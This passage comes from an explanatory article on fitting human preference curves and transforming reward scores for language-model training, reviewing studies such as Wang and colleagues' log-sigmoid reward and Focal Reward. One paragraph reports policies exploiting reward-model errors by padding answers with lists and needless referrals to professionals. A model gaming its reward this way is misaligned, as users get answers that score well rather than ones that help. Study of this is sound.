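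The method can also create plateaus. To keep training stable, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues limit each reshaped quality to values between 0 and 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't predict any choice with a probability above about 73%. Suppose a person always ranks four amounts in the same order and never calls two of them equivalent. If all pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the model treats the two lowest-ranked amounts as equal and the two highest-ranked amounts as equal.

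In simulations, after 100 questions about individual qualities, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned several tasks together. The simulated people's true rewards had the form the method assumes, a weighted sum of reshaped qualities. A study with 12 people showed that real users can answer such questions.

**Monotone regression.** The weakest assumption with a name is that more of a quality never lowers the score. Fitting the best curve or surface that satisfies it is called isotonic regression. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, apply it to ratings, where an evaluator scores several qualities and then gives an overall mark. They minimise

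average (fitted mark − actual mark)² + λ × average (fitted mark − mark from a linear model)²

When λ is 0, the fit can take any non-decreasing shape, and as λ grows it approaches a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah try a range of values and keep the one that best predicts marks left out of the fit.

They chose this because the usual ways of making a linear model nonlinear can fail badly. If a weighted sum scores an item with marks of 1 and 2 on two qualities above an item with 2 and 1, the second quality must have the larger weight, so the sum must also score 2 and 3 above 3 and 2. People's preferences need not follow this pattern. Kitch and Shah prove that for some non-decreasing preferences, models with curved qualities, interactions between them and a curved final score have an error that no amount of data removes. Isotonic regression converges, but slowly. Their bound on its error shrinks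 roughly as N^(−1/d) with N ratings and d qualities, so with six qualities it takes 64 times as many ratings to halve the bound.

We could impose the same constraint on Bradley–Terry scores. The scores then couldn't represent the person in the kettle example who eventually finds long answers annoying, and they would sometimes show plateaus by chance. In nearly three out of ten samples of 100 answers, the reader picks 12 tips over 16 more often than the reverse. When that happens, and those answers are the only evidence on the pair, a monotone fit gives both amounts the same score.

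The neural networks in most reward models can bend in any of these ways. The shape of the fitted curve depends on the data, the network's design and when training stops, and researchers can fit it without stating an assumption that others could check. On simulated ratings and hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah found that their method had similar or lower error than neural networks and tree ensembles whose outputs they had constrained never to decrease.

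### Choosing the next pair

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, therefore studies active learning, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if we knew the curve

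Entropy measures the uncertainty, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 bit for a coin toss. The subtraction matters because an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. The candidate curves may predict different answers, in which case the answer helps to choose between them, or the person may be nearly indifferent, in which case the answer is mostly noise. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy but whose answer the model can't predict.

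Suppose we think the reader's true curve and the straight line from the earlier example are equally probable:

| Comparison | Levelling-off curve | Straight line | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tips against 0 | 87% | 68% | 0.039 bits |
| 8 against 4 | 67% | 68% | less than 0.001 bits |
| 16 against 12 | 52% | 68% | 0.018 bits |
| 16 against 8 | 59% | 81% | 0.045 bits |
| 16 against 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

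The algorithm would choose the pair 16 and 8. Random sampling would often choose pairs such as 8 and 4, for which the two curves predict the same preference.

The same rule ranks confirming a plateau below almost any other question. If the curve might either still rise between 12 and 16 tips or be flat there, the two possibilities predict 52% and 50%, so each comparison provides only about 0.0004 bits of information. The low priority is sensible if engineers use a large γ in the tilting formula, since with γ = 1 a gap of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by only 1.1. With γ = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 2.6, so it matters more whether the curve is flat.

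Wei and colleagues describe the standard polyhedral method, by Toubia and others, which instead looks for two options that the person should find about equally attractive, so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. This is the most efficient question if the person never errs, but it is also the question a noisy rater is most likely to answer at random, which is why the second term in the information formula lowers its score.

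Wei and colleagues also assume a rater who makes no errors, but they choose the cuts before the questions. They find the smallest ball that contains all the remaining possibilities, plan a set of perpendicular cuts through its centre, and then construct questions whose answers make those cuts. The standard method can make several nearly parallel cuts, which leave the remaining set long and thin, and no one had proved that it converges.

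### Do people's preferences bend?

Interviews suggest that many people's preferences level off. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants discussed which facts about patients matter, chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear rules, such as counting a fact only in certain circumstances. Some also ignored most of the facts to make the decision manageable, and four changed their minds during the conversation.

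These are people's accounts of how they decide, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses is a reason not to take such accounts at face value. People may also state a simple rule in an interview when their actual preference is smoother.

Large sets of ratings also show nonlinear preferences. Kitch and Shah fitted their model to four sets of Tripadvisor reviews, each with between about 197,000 and 371,000 ratings. Travellers rated six aspects of a hotel and their overall stay from one to five stars. With the other aspects fixed at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating considerably, while raising service, location or value from four to five did almost nothing.

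Kitch and Shah's model predicted overall ratings with 8 to 12% less squared error than a linear model. Much of the error comes from disagreement among travellers, which no model of the six aspects could remove. When Kitch and Shah subtracted an estimate of this unavoidable error, their model's remaining error was 54 to 69% lower than the linear model's. The linear model is therefore nearly as good at predicting the next rating but much worse at describing what travellers value. The curves also reflect how people use stars, since a step from four to five stars may not add the same utility as a step from one to two.

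Not every curve flattens. In 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, one extra point for a quality such as soundness raised a paper's overall rating by about 0.4 points when its other marks were low and by about 1.2 when they were high. Separate curves for each quality can't capture this dependence on the other marks. When Kitch and Shah chose λ using held-back data, they got 0, the setting furthest from a weighted sum.

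### Why a real curve can make predictions worse

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether curves help predict individual choices by fitting a linear and a quadratic Bradley–Terry model to each person separately and checking both on that person's held-out choices. The kidney choices include those of Boerstler and colleagues. The food-rescue choices come from 19 people involved in a charity that distributes donated food. The Moral Machine choices concern which people a self-driving car should spare, and the Community Alignment choices are between chat responses.

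| Dataset | Choices per person | Weights, linear / quadratic | Log loss, linear / quadratic | Accuracy, linear / quadratic | People whom the curve helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 / 10 | 0.285 / 0.263 | 87.8% / 89.1% | 56 of 77 |
| Food rescue | 45 | 7 / 14 | 0.447 / 0.542 | 79.5% / 77.6% | 3 of 19 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 20 / 40 | 1.005 / 2.024 | 60.1% / 58.6% | 1 of 200 |
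| Community Alignment | 57 | 15 / 30 | 0.512 / 0.544 | 74.5% / 77.3% | 1,079 of 2,387 |

Log loss is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the held-out choices, and lower is better. The quadratic model had a lower log loss than the linear model only on the kidney data, where its accuracy came close to the limit set by people's inconsistency. Participants changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of a person could be right on more than 93.1% of them. The quadratic model was right on 92.5% and the linear model on 89.9%.

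The kidney data have 48 choices for each weight in the quadratic model, the food-rescue data about three, and the Moral Machine data fewer than two. With so few choices per weight in the last two datasets, the extra weights mostly fit noise in a person's answers. On the Moral Machine data, even the linear model had a higher log loss than a coin toss (0.693), so its 20 weights were already too many for 69 choices.

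A poor fit on 45 choices is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. In the tips example, telling a strongly curved preference from a linear one took about 20 answers to the most informative question, with only one quality and no competing explanations. The food-rescue participants gave 45 answers to cover seven qualities, and nobody chose the pairs to reveal curves. A model with 14 weights could fail to find a real threshold in a person's choices, even if that person could describe it to an interviewer in one sentence.

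The results also depend on how analysts limit the curve's flexibility. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the same fixed penalty on large weights in every dataset. Kitch and Shah's approach, which uses the data to set how far the model departs from linear, might have done less harm on the small datasets. In their simulations with two qualities and linear preferences, it did about as well as linear regression even with 50 ratings.

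They also simulated a case in which an item is only as good as its weaker quality. Linear regression's average error was 1.2 times that of their method with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. The linear model's error stopped falling after about 400 ratings because no weighted sum of the qualities can represent this preference.

Another explanation for the Community Alignment result is that its 15 features came from a neural network's representation of the text, so they may already contain the curves that a squared term would add. On that dataset, the quadratic model picked the preferred response more often but had a worse log loss. It must therefore have been overconfident in some of its mistakes, which matters to anyone who uses the sizes of the score gaps.

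Pooling people provides more data, but it estimates the group's average preference, which may not match any one person's. If half of a group ignores a patient's age until 50 and the other half until 70, the pooled curve rises in two steps, which matches nobody's rule. Kitch and Shah's hotel curves are averages over hundreds of thousands of reviews, so they show that travellers' ratings flatten on average, but not how any one traveller's ratings flatten.

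Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much a group would lose if a system assumed the wrong shape. If people's utilities are quadratic and the system always picks the option with the higher group utility under a linear model, the group loses 1.1% of the achievable gain on the kidney data and at most 4.0% on the other datasets. The losses are small because the two models mostly disagree when the options have nearly equal utility. This calculation covers options similar to those people had already compared. For 16 tips against none, the straight line matches the reader's true curve exactly, but at 40 tips the line gives a score of 7.4 while the reader's utility is still just under 3.

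## Why does the fitted score keep rising when people stop caring?

In the tips example, the fitted score levelled off because the reader chose almost at random between 12 and 16 tips. But a Bradley–Terry score can keep rising after people have stopped caring much, because it measures how reliably they pick one option over another, and people can reliably pick an improvement that means little to them.

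In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a response that beats a reference response 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Their scores are the log-odds of winning, 4.6 and 6.9, which differ by 2.3. In the tilting formula with γ = 1, that difference multiplies the odds of producing the better response rather than the other by 10. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between the two if the reference is already good.

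If the scores are right, people who compare the two responses directly pick the better one 91% of the time, though people who can hardly tell two things apart should split almost evenly. They may really pick it that often but gain little from it, as with the answer that differs only by a spelling mistake. They may instead split almost evenly, in which case the Bradley–Terry model is wrong at the extremes. Or the gap may be an error in the network's scores, since few training comparisons distinguish a 99% winner from a 99.9% winner, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can do so reliably. Flattening the high scores would help in all three cases, so better results after flattening don't prove that people had stopped caring.

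Near-ties between good responses seem to be common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that annotators often favour different responses whose average scores are similar, and that existing reward models don't learn to recognise several responses as equally good. But similar averages can hide strong individual preferences, so this is as much evidence of disagreement as of indifference.

### Rewarding the chance that a response is good enough

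Wang and colleagues change the aim of training. They want the new policy to produce what the old policy would produce if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response among the good ones is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it is good. An exponent controls how strongly training pushes in that direction:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(response is good)^(1 ÷ γ)

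The tilting formula has exp(utility ÷ γ) where this one has P(response is good)^(1 ÷ γ), so the two agree if

utility = ln P(response is good)

Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of that is F(score − reference score), where F is the logistic curve. This gives

utility = ln F(score − reference score)

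which they call the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. "Sigmoid" is another name for the logistic curve, and "centred" refers to the subtraction.

| Wins against the reference | Score − reference score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.30 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 |

Utility rises almost one for one with the score far below the reference and flattens towards a ceiling of 0 above it. The slope is the probability that the reference would win, so utility rises by about 0.99 per logit for a response that wins 1% of the time and about 0.01 per logit for one that wins 99%. For the two excellent responses, training now multiplies the odds by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01, instead of 10.

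The ceiling also limits how much training can raise the odds of any response relative to one that equals the reference. With γ = 1, training can at most double those odds, because the equal response has a 50% chance of being good. With γ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 1,000, while the ratio between the two excellent responses is still only 1.09. A smaller γ is realistic, since Wang and colleagues needed a lower KL penalty weight with transformed scores than with raw ones to move the policy equally far.

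### Where the bend goes

Subtracting the reference score is essential because comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. That constant cancels with raw scores but not inside ln F, so without a reference the amount of flattening would depend on whatever constant the fit happened to produce. Suppose the network scores three responses 0, 1 and 2. With no reference and γ = 1, the transformed scores multiply the odds of the best against the worst by 1.8. If the network had scored the same responses 10, 11 and 12, training would barely change the odds, and if it had scored them −10, −9 and −8, the factor would be 7.4, as with raw scores.

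Wang and colleagues separately tested subtracting the reference and bending the score on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected, because the reference is a constant that cancels. Bending the score with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than leaving the score unchanged.

For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". No stock answer is helpful enough to be the reference for helpfulness, so they drew 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. They then trained small models to predict the average and spread of those scores, and set the reference at the 85th percentile of a normal distribution with the predicted average and spread.

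The bend therefore sits where the starting model's best 15% of responses begin, which may not be where a person's interest fades. The reader in the last section gains little beyond 12 tips. If a weak model's 85th-percentile answer has 5 tips, the reward starts to flatten at 5, even though the reader would still welcome more. A stronger starting model would move the bend upwards, even if the reader's preferences stayed the same.

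To test the transformation, Wang and colleagues trained a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on public comparisons collected by Anthropic. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two AI judges then compared the trained policies with the starting model. One was a larger reward model that training never optimised against, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better of two responses. According to both judges, policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence tested.

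The larger reward model, not people, judged these responses. It had learned from the same comparisons with the same loss as the smaller one, so it may have shared some of the smaller one's mistakes. A response also counted as a win only if it passed the starting model's 85th percentile for helpfulness or 95th for harmlessness, which ignores gains above that threshold much as the transformed reward does. The PaLM 2 comparisons don't have this second problem.

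The responses are better evidence of why flattening helped. Policies trained on raw scores increasingly wrote lists when asked for help, and told people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer when asked something sensitive. The reward models scored both habits highly, though neither is a real improvement. Policies trained on transformed scores did this much less, and they produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. This suggests that much of the benefit came from not optimizing for the reward model's errors, which would be useful even if people's utility never levelled off.

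### When every quality has to be good enough

The same definition can cover several qualities. For example, a response could count as good only if it beats a reference on helpfulness and a reference on harmlessness. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed scores, so adding transformed scores acts like a logical "and".

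Summing raw scores can give a balanced response and a lopsided one the same total. Suppose one response beats each reference 90% of the time, and another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. The first has odds of 9 on each quality, and the second has odds of 9 ÷ 11 and 99. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the summed raw scores are equal and training doesn't favour either response. The chances of passing on both qualities are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second, so with γ = 1 the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by 1.8.

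The independence assumption concerns repeated verdicts on one fixed response, so helpful responses can be more harmful on average without violating it. It fails if one oversight affects both verdicts, for example when a rater misses a wrong dose in a medical answer and so calls it both helpful and safe. Separate reward models for each quality do not capture such links, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

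In their example, the independence assumption hardly matters. Whatever the correlation between the two verdicts, a response that passes each test 90% of the time passes both 80% to 90% of the time, and the lopsided response passes both 44% or 45% of the time, so the ratio stays between 1.8 and 2.0. But a response that passes each test half the time could pass both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, and independence puts it at 25%. If the references are the starting model's median scores, a typical response early in training passes each test about half the time.

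Wang and colleagues don't weight the transformed scores, but their reference levels have the same effect. When a response is level with the reference, a small gain raises its transformed score by 0.50 per logit. If engineers lower that reference by one logit, the same gain raises it by 0.27 per logit, and training shifts towards the other quality. Wang and colleagues based their references on the weights that had worked best for raw scores. For picking the best of many responses, equal weights had worked best, so they set both references to the median. For reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say better settings probably exist.

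Wang and colleagues tried raw-score weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses. It had an advantage even where the policy had moved little and had few chances to exploit errors, which they attribute to the logical "and". However, the win condition was also an "and", so a response that was far more helpful but fell just short on harmlessness would count as a failure, even though a user might prefer it.

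### A curve from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, base their curve on the Inada conditions, which economists impose on utility functions. More bread, for example, always adds utility, but each loaf adds less than the one before. The value of another loaf shrinks towards zero as the supply grows without limit, and grows without limit as the supply runs out.

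A standard function with these properties is U(c) = (c^(1−κ) − 1) ÷ (1 − κ), which becomes ln c when κ = 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply it only above a threshold τ:

transformed score = U(score − τ + 1) if the score is above τ

transformed score = β × (score − τ) otherwise

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory response, β sets the penalty for falling short, and κ sets how quickly further gains lose value. Below the threshold the function is a straight line, so the value of an improvement doesn't keep growing as the score falls. In a small grid search, β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 0 had the highest average win rate on held-back prompts. With these values, points below 0 count double and the score above 0 follows a logarithm.

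Applying each reward to the pair of excellent responses, with τ at the reference's score and γ = 1, shows how much the choice of curve matters:

| Reward | Training multiplies the odds of the 99.9% response against the 99% response by |
|---|---|
| Raw Bradley–Terry score | 10 |
| Inada transformation with the chosen settings | 1.4 |
| Log-sigmoid-centred transformation | 1.01 |

All three rows order every pair of responses to a prompt the same way and, as with Ana and Ben, no number of comparisons could show which row describes people.

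In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. They trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model on this reward, and a larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the transformed version won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

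The comparison favored the transformation, because a search had tuned it while the plain sum used fixed equal weights. Doubling low harmlessness scores is also partly a way of giving harmlessness more weight. The plain sum also produced an unusually bad policy. In one published example, it answered a question about hot-dog toppings with a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then switched off one part of the curve at a time:

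| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and flattening | 75% | 52% |
| Penalty only | 65% | 60% |
| Flattening only | 88%, with 82% ties | 7% |

Removing the flattening lowers the average of the two win rates only from 63.5% to 62.5%. The part of the curve where people care less about further gains therefore made little difference, and most of the benefit came from punishing low harmlessness scores. Flattening alone did badly because the policy dodged questions. This is puzzling, since flattening high harmlessness scores should have made dodging less rewarding.

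A fixed threshold is also hard to justify if the zero of the Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt. A constant reference hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' test, but the logarithm may be less sensitive to a bad threshold, because it keeps rising when the threshold is too low. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say the choice of threshold needs more work.

### Gains and losses from a baseline

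Psychology offers a different curve. In prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and Tversky, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Each further gain matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, build a training loss on this idea. It needs neither pairs nor a separate reward model, only single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. In the notation of *MR-Align* (2025), which applies the method to factual accuracy, the loss is the average over all examples of

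λ − v(response)

where v is the value of the response as a gain or loss from a baseline, and λ is a constant that keeps the loss from going negative.

The score inside v is ln(new probability ÷ old probability). By the tilting formula, this equals a reward score divided by γ, minus a constant that depends on the prompt, so every policy implies a set of scores. For a desirable response, v is the logistic function of the implied score minus the baseline, and for an undesirable one the sign of that difference is reversed. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 at the baseline and about 0.05 three logits away on either side. Training therefore has the most effect on responses near the baseline and little effect on those that the policy already strongly favours or avoids. The log-sigmoid reward, by contrast, keeps its full slope for very poor responses.

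Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this method did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs. They suggest that such losses work partly because they reflect human biases. The results don't establish that, because a flat loss also limits the damage from wrong labels, which would help even if every rater had a linear utility. They also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting, which is easier to explain if the curve is a training device than if it describes a stable feature of people. The method flattens the pressure to make a response more probable, which is different from the value a reader gets from a longer or more accurate answer.

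### Which qualities still have room to improve

The curves so far stay fixed while the policy improves, but *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward during training. It uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an AI judge uses to score each response. Engineers usually combine these scores with fixed weights. Scores on easy criteria such as fluency get high early in training, but under fixed weights further small gains on them still count, so a polished response can beat one that does what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for first-person role play, and fixed weights gave a high reward to a detailed answer that ignored this.

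For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. The judge compares them in pairs and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A response earns 2 points for a clear win on the weighted total and 1 point for a narrow one, and loses as many for a defeat. Huang and colleagues then average the eight responses' scores on each criterion, counting the better responses more, and divide by 10. The result, P, estimates how close the criterion is to its maximum, and each weight becomes

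new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P)²

with a small constant inside the brackets to keep it above zero. They rescale the weights to their old total and calculate the rewards again.

Suppose fluency and role play start with equal weights, and the good responses average 9 on fluency and 7 on role play. The factors are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.3² = 0.09, so fluency ends up with 10% of the weight and role play with 90%.

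Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen language models this way and tested them on six benchmarks. Their method beat the best fixed-weight version in all 18 comparisons when it started from weights proposed by another AI model, and in 17 when it started from equal weights. The best average gains were between 1.4 and 2.5 points, depending on the model. On criteria where the smallest model had initially done badly, the average score rose from 3.2 to 5.2 with fixed weights and to 5.7 with adjusted ones, with no loss on easy criteria.

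Continually adjusting the weights seems to matter most. When the new weights were calculated once and frozen, the smallest model averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with ordinary fixed weights (46.1), compared with 48.6 for the full method. A rule that put the weight on a response's worst criterion, which resembles a strict "and", did worse on average than a plain weighted sum for all three models.

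"Saturated" here means close to the top of the judge's scale. If every response scores 9 on a criterion, that criterion loses weight even if users would greatly value a 10. Hard criteria gain weight even if few users care about them. The starting weights offset these effects only to the extent that they already reflect importance.

Huang and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone cannot show how much room for improvement is left. If the judge adds 2 points to every score on one criterion, the differences between responses stay the same, and so do the wins and losses, but P rises by 0.2. Scores of 3 and 5 produce the same comparison as scores of 7 and 9, even though the first pair leaves more room. The method therefore needs absolute scores, and if those are badly calibrated, the weights will be wrong too.

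The log-sigmoid method is missing the same information, so it defines "good enough" relative to other responses, a standard that comparisons can measure. But a response can beat 85% of the alternatives and still leave a person unsatisfied.

### Bounded rewards for failed attempts

Engineers sometimes limit a score for reasons unrelated to anyone's satisfaction. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train AI agents to fix software bugs. Automatic tests give each attempt a reward of 1 if the fix works and 0 if it fails. When every attempt at a bug fails, the rewards are all equal, so they provide no training signal. Wu and colleagues have the policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts against the correct fix and judge which made more progress. The policy also grades each preference as slight, clear or strong, and the preference then counts once, twice or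 three times in a Bradley–Terry fit.

Wu and colleagues turn the fitted scores into small rewards. They subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. Attempts within half a standard deviation of the average (the "dead zone") get 0, and an S-shaped curve maps the rest to values between −1 and 1. They then centre these values, rescale them so that the largest has size 1, and multiply by 0.15. A failed attempt can therefore never earn more than 0.15, compared with 1 for a working fix.

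If four failed attempts have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their rewards are 0.15, 0, −0.075 and −0.075. If the best attempt had scored 30 instead of 3, the rewards would be the same. The method discards most of the information about distances between the Bradley–Terry scores, which is reasonable when the same model made the attempts and judged them.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tests alone gave a success rate of 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Adding the comparisons raised it to 32.0% without the dead zone or the S-shaped curve, 32.6% with the dead zone and 33.2% with both. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the rankings probably carried useful information. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker, because repeated evaluations of the final model had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

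### Do the curves match people's preferences?

None of these methods measured its curve from people. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a stated goal, Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned theirs against an AI judge, and the researchers chose the bounds in the software experiment.

The difference questions described earlier could test this directly. Researchers could show raters three responses that beat the reference 25%, 50% and 90% of the time, and ask whether the improvement from the worst to the middle or from the middle to the best is larger. In raw scores, the improvements are 1.1 and 2.2 logits, so the second should seem twice as large. After the log-sigmoid transformation, they are 0.69 and 0.59, so the first should seem slightly larger. The first should also seem larger under the Inada transformation, with its chosen settings and the threshold at the reference, where the improvements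 are 2.2 and 1.2. No one seems to have published a study that asked raters this question, though one may exist.

The nearest thing to a human check is a study of how much people gain when training pursues an imperfect score. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They took one rater's marks, or an AI judge's, as the score to optimise, and shifted probability towards high-scoring items with the tilting formula. They then calculated how the other people's average rating changed. For a small KL divergence d, the gain is approximately

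A × √d + B × d

where A measures how closely the score tracks the human ratings, and B measures how the gain bends. Even when B is 0, ten times the divergence brings only about three times the gain, because of the square root. A gain that flattens as the KL divergence grows is therefore no sign that people have had enough. The informative number is B. If the scores are spread symmetrically around their average, B is negative when the items with extreme scores have below-average ratings, which is what we would expect if ratings stopped rising at the top.

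Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone, so the bend is worth measuring. But B could be negative because people stopped caring, because the score misidentifies the best items, or because good items already have nearly the highest possible rating.

Their predictions also cover only divergences up to 0.10, while Wang and colleagues examined policies at a divergence of about 14, where the raw and transformed rewards differ most. Choi and colleagues didn't test either transformation, but researchers could do so with the same kind of data if people repeatedly rated responses that a reward model had also scored. They could then plot the average rating against the score for each prompt and see whether the curve bends near the 85th percentile, or anywhere at all.

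## Who sets the weights when people judge the whole response?

Several of the curves in the last section needed someone to choose numbers. Wang and colleagues tried a range of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues searched for a good threshold and penalty. Engineers seem to avoid such choices when they ask raters which response is better overall. A rater who picks a correct but clumsy answer over a polished one with a small mistake has weighed accuracy against polish without anyone assigning a weight to either.

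People easily make trade-offs between the qualities of a response but explain them badly, and the right trade-off varies with the request. Polish matters more in a wedding speech than in a shopping list, for example. A reward model can learn this from overall choices, while one fixed formula can't express it. But the raters and the conditions they work in also shape the trade-offs in the data. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface.

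### Reading the weights back

Suppose someone scores every response from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for polish. We can then fit raters' overall choices with

log-odds that A beats B = w₁ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w₂ × (polish of A − polish of B)

This is the logistic regression on feature differences from the section on noisy choices. The fitted w₁ and w₂ are implicit weights because no rater stated them. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, a response that is one point more accurate and equally polished wins 69% of the time, and one that is one point more polished and equally accurate wins 55%.

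The ratio w₂ ÷ w₁ is the exchange rate between the two qualities. Here it is 0.25, so raters would give up a quarter of a point of accuracy for one point of polish, and a response that is one point less accurate needs four more points of polish to make up for it. An exchange rate shouldn't be applied far beyond the comparisons used to estimate it. In the earlier kettle example, naming the descaler added 1.5 points and every hundred words subtracted 0.2, which implies that people would accept 750 extra words to learn the name, but few would. If utility is curved, the rate depends on the levels of accuracy and polish. At any point it equals the slope of utility in polish divided by its slope in accuracy, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution.

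Exchange rates are easier to compare across groups of raters than weights are. If one group's perceptions fluctuate twice as much as another's, both of its weights halve, but their ratio, which is the exchange rate, stays the same.

Market researchers use the same arithmetic in conjoint analysis. They might ask people to choose between descriptions of laptops that differ in price and battery life, then fit a weight to each attribute. Dividing the weight on battery life by the weight on price shows how much more people would pay for an extra hour. The researchers write the descriptions, so they can vary battery life independently of price. In preference data, AI systems usually write the responses, and qualities such as length, detail and formatting tend to rise together.

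Engineers can still choose which responses to show. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) try to learn as much as possible about the preference model from a limited number of human judgements by computing how often to ask about each list of candidate answers. A good design makes the estimated weights more precise, but if the formula is wrong, the choice of pairs can also change the values of those weights.

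### The same reader, opposite weights

Consider a reader who thinks an answer is only as good as its weaker quality:

utility = min(accuracy, polish)

This reader has no use for a well-written answer that is mostly wrong or a correct one that nobody can follow, so an answer's utility is the lower of its accuracy and polish scores. Suppose the reader chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, and all the comparisons are between answers from a fluent but unreliable chatbot. These answers score 3 or 4 for accuracy and 7 or 8 for polish, so the reader's utility always equals the accuracy score. The fitted weights are therefore 1 on accuracy and 0 on polish.

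Now suppose the comparisons come from a chatbot whose responses are accurate but badly written, scoring 7 or 8 for accuracy and 3 or 4 for polish. The same reader's choices then give weights of 0 on accuracy and 1 on polish.

Mixing pairs from the two chatbots gives weights between those that each chatbot's pairs give alone. For example, if 80% of the pairs come from the fluent chatbot, a response that is a point better on both qualities still wins 73% of the time, because it does so whichever chatbot wrote the pair. That is log-odds of 1, so the two weights must add up to 1. When one response is a point more accurate and the other a point more polished, the more accurate one wins 73% of the fluent chatbot's pairs and 27% of the other's. The average, weighted by each chatbot's share of the pairs, is 64%, or log-odds of 0.57, which must equal the accuracy weight minus the polish weight.

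| Pairs in which accuracy is scarcer | Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

The reader is the same in every row, so the weights differ only because the mix of pairs does. None of these weights is right in general, because the reader cares about only one quality in each answer, and which one depends on the answer. Training with any of them could do harm. With the weights from the first row, an answer with 9 for accuracy and 2 for polish scores far above one with 4 and 8, although the reader's utility is 2 for the first answer and 4 for the second.

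A neural network isn't limited to fixed weights, and it could learn the reader's actual rule from enough pairs where accuracy is the scarcer quality and enough where polish is. If it is trained only on the fluent chatbot's answers, nothing in its data shows that polish ever matters. Training the chatbot with this reward model would then raise accuracy until polish became the scarcer quality, after which the reward model would be wrong about nearly every new answer. Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy improves, as Christiano and colleagues did, partly fixes this.

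### What a dataset can measure

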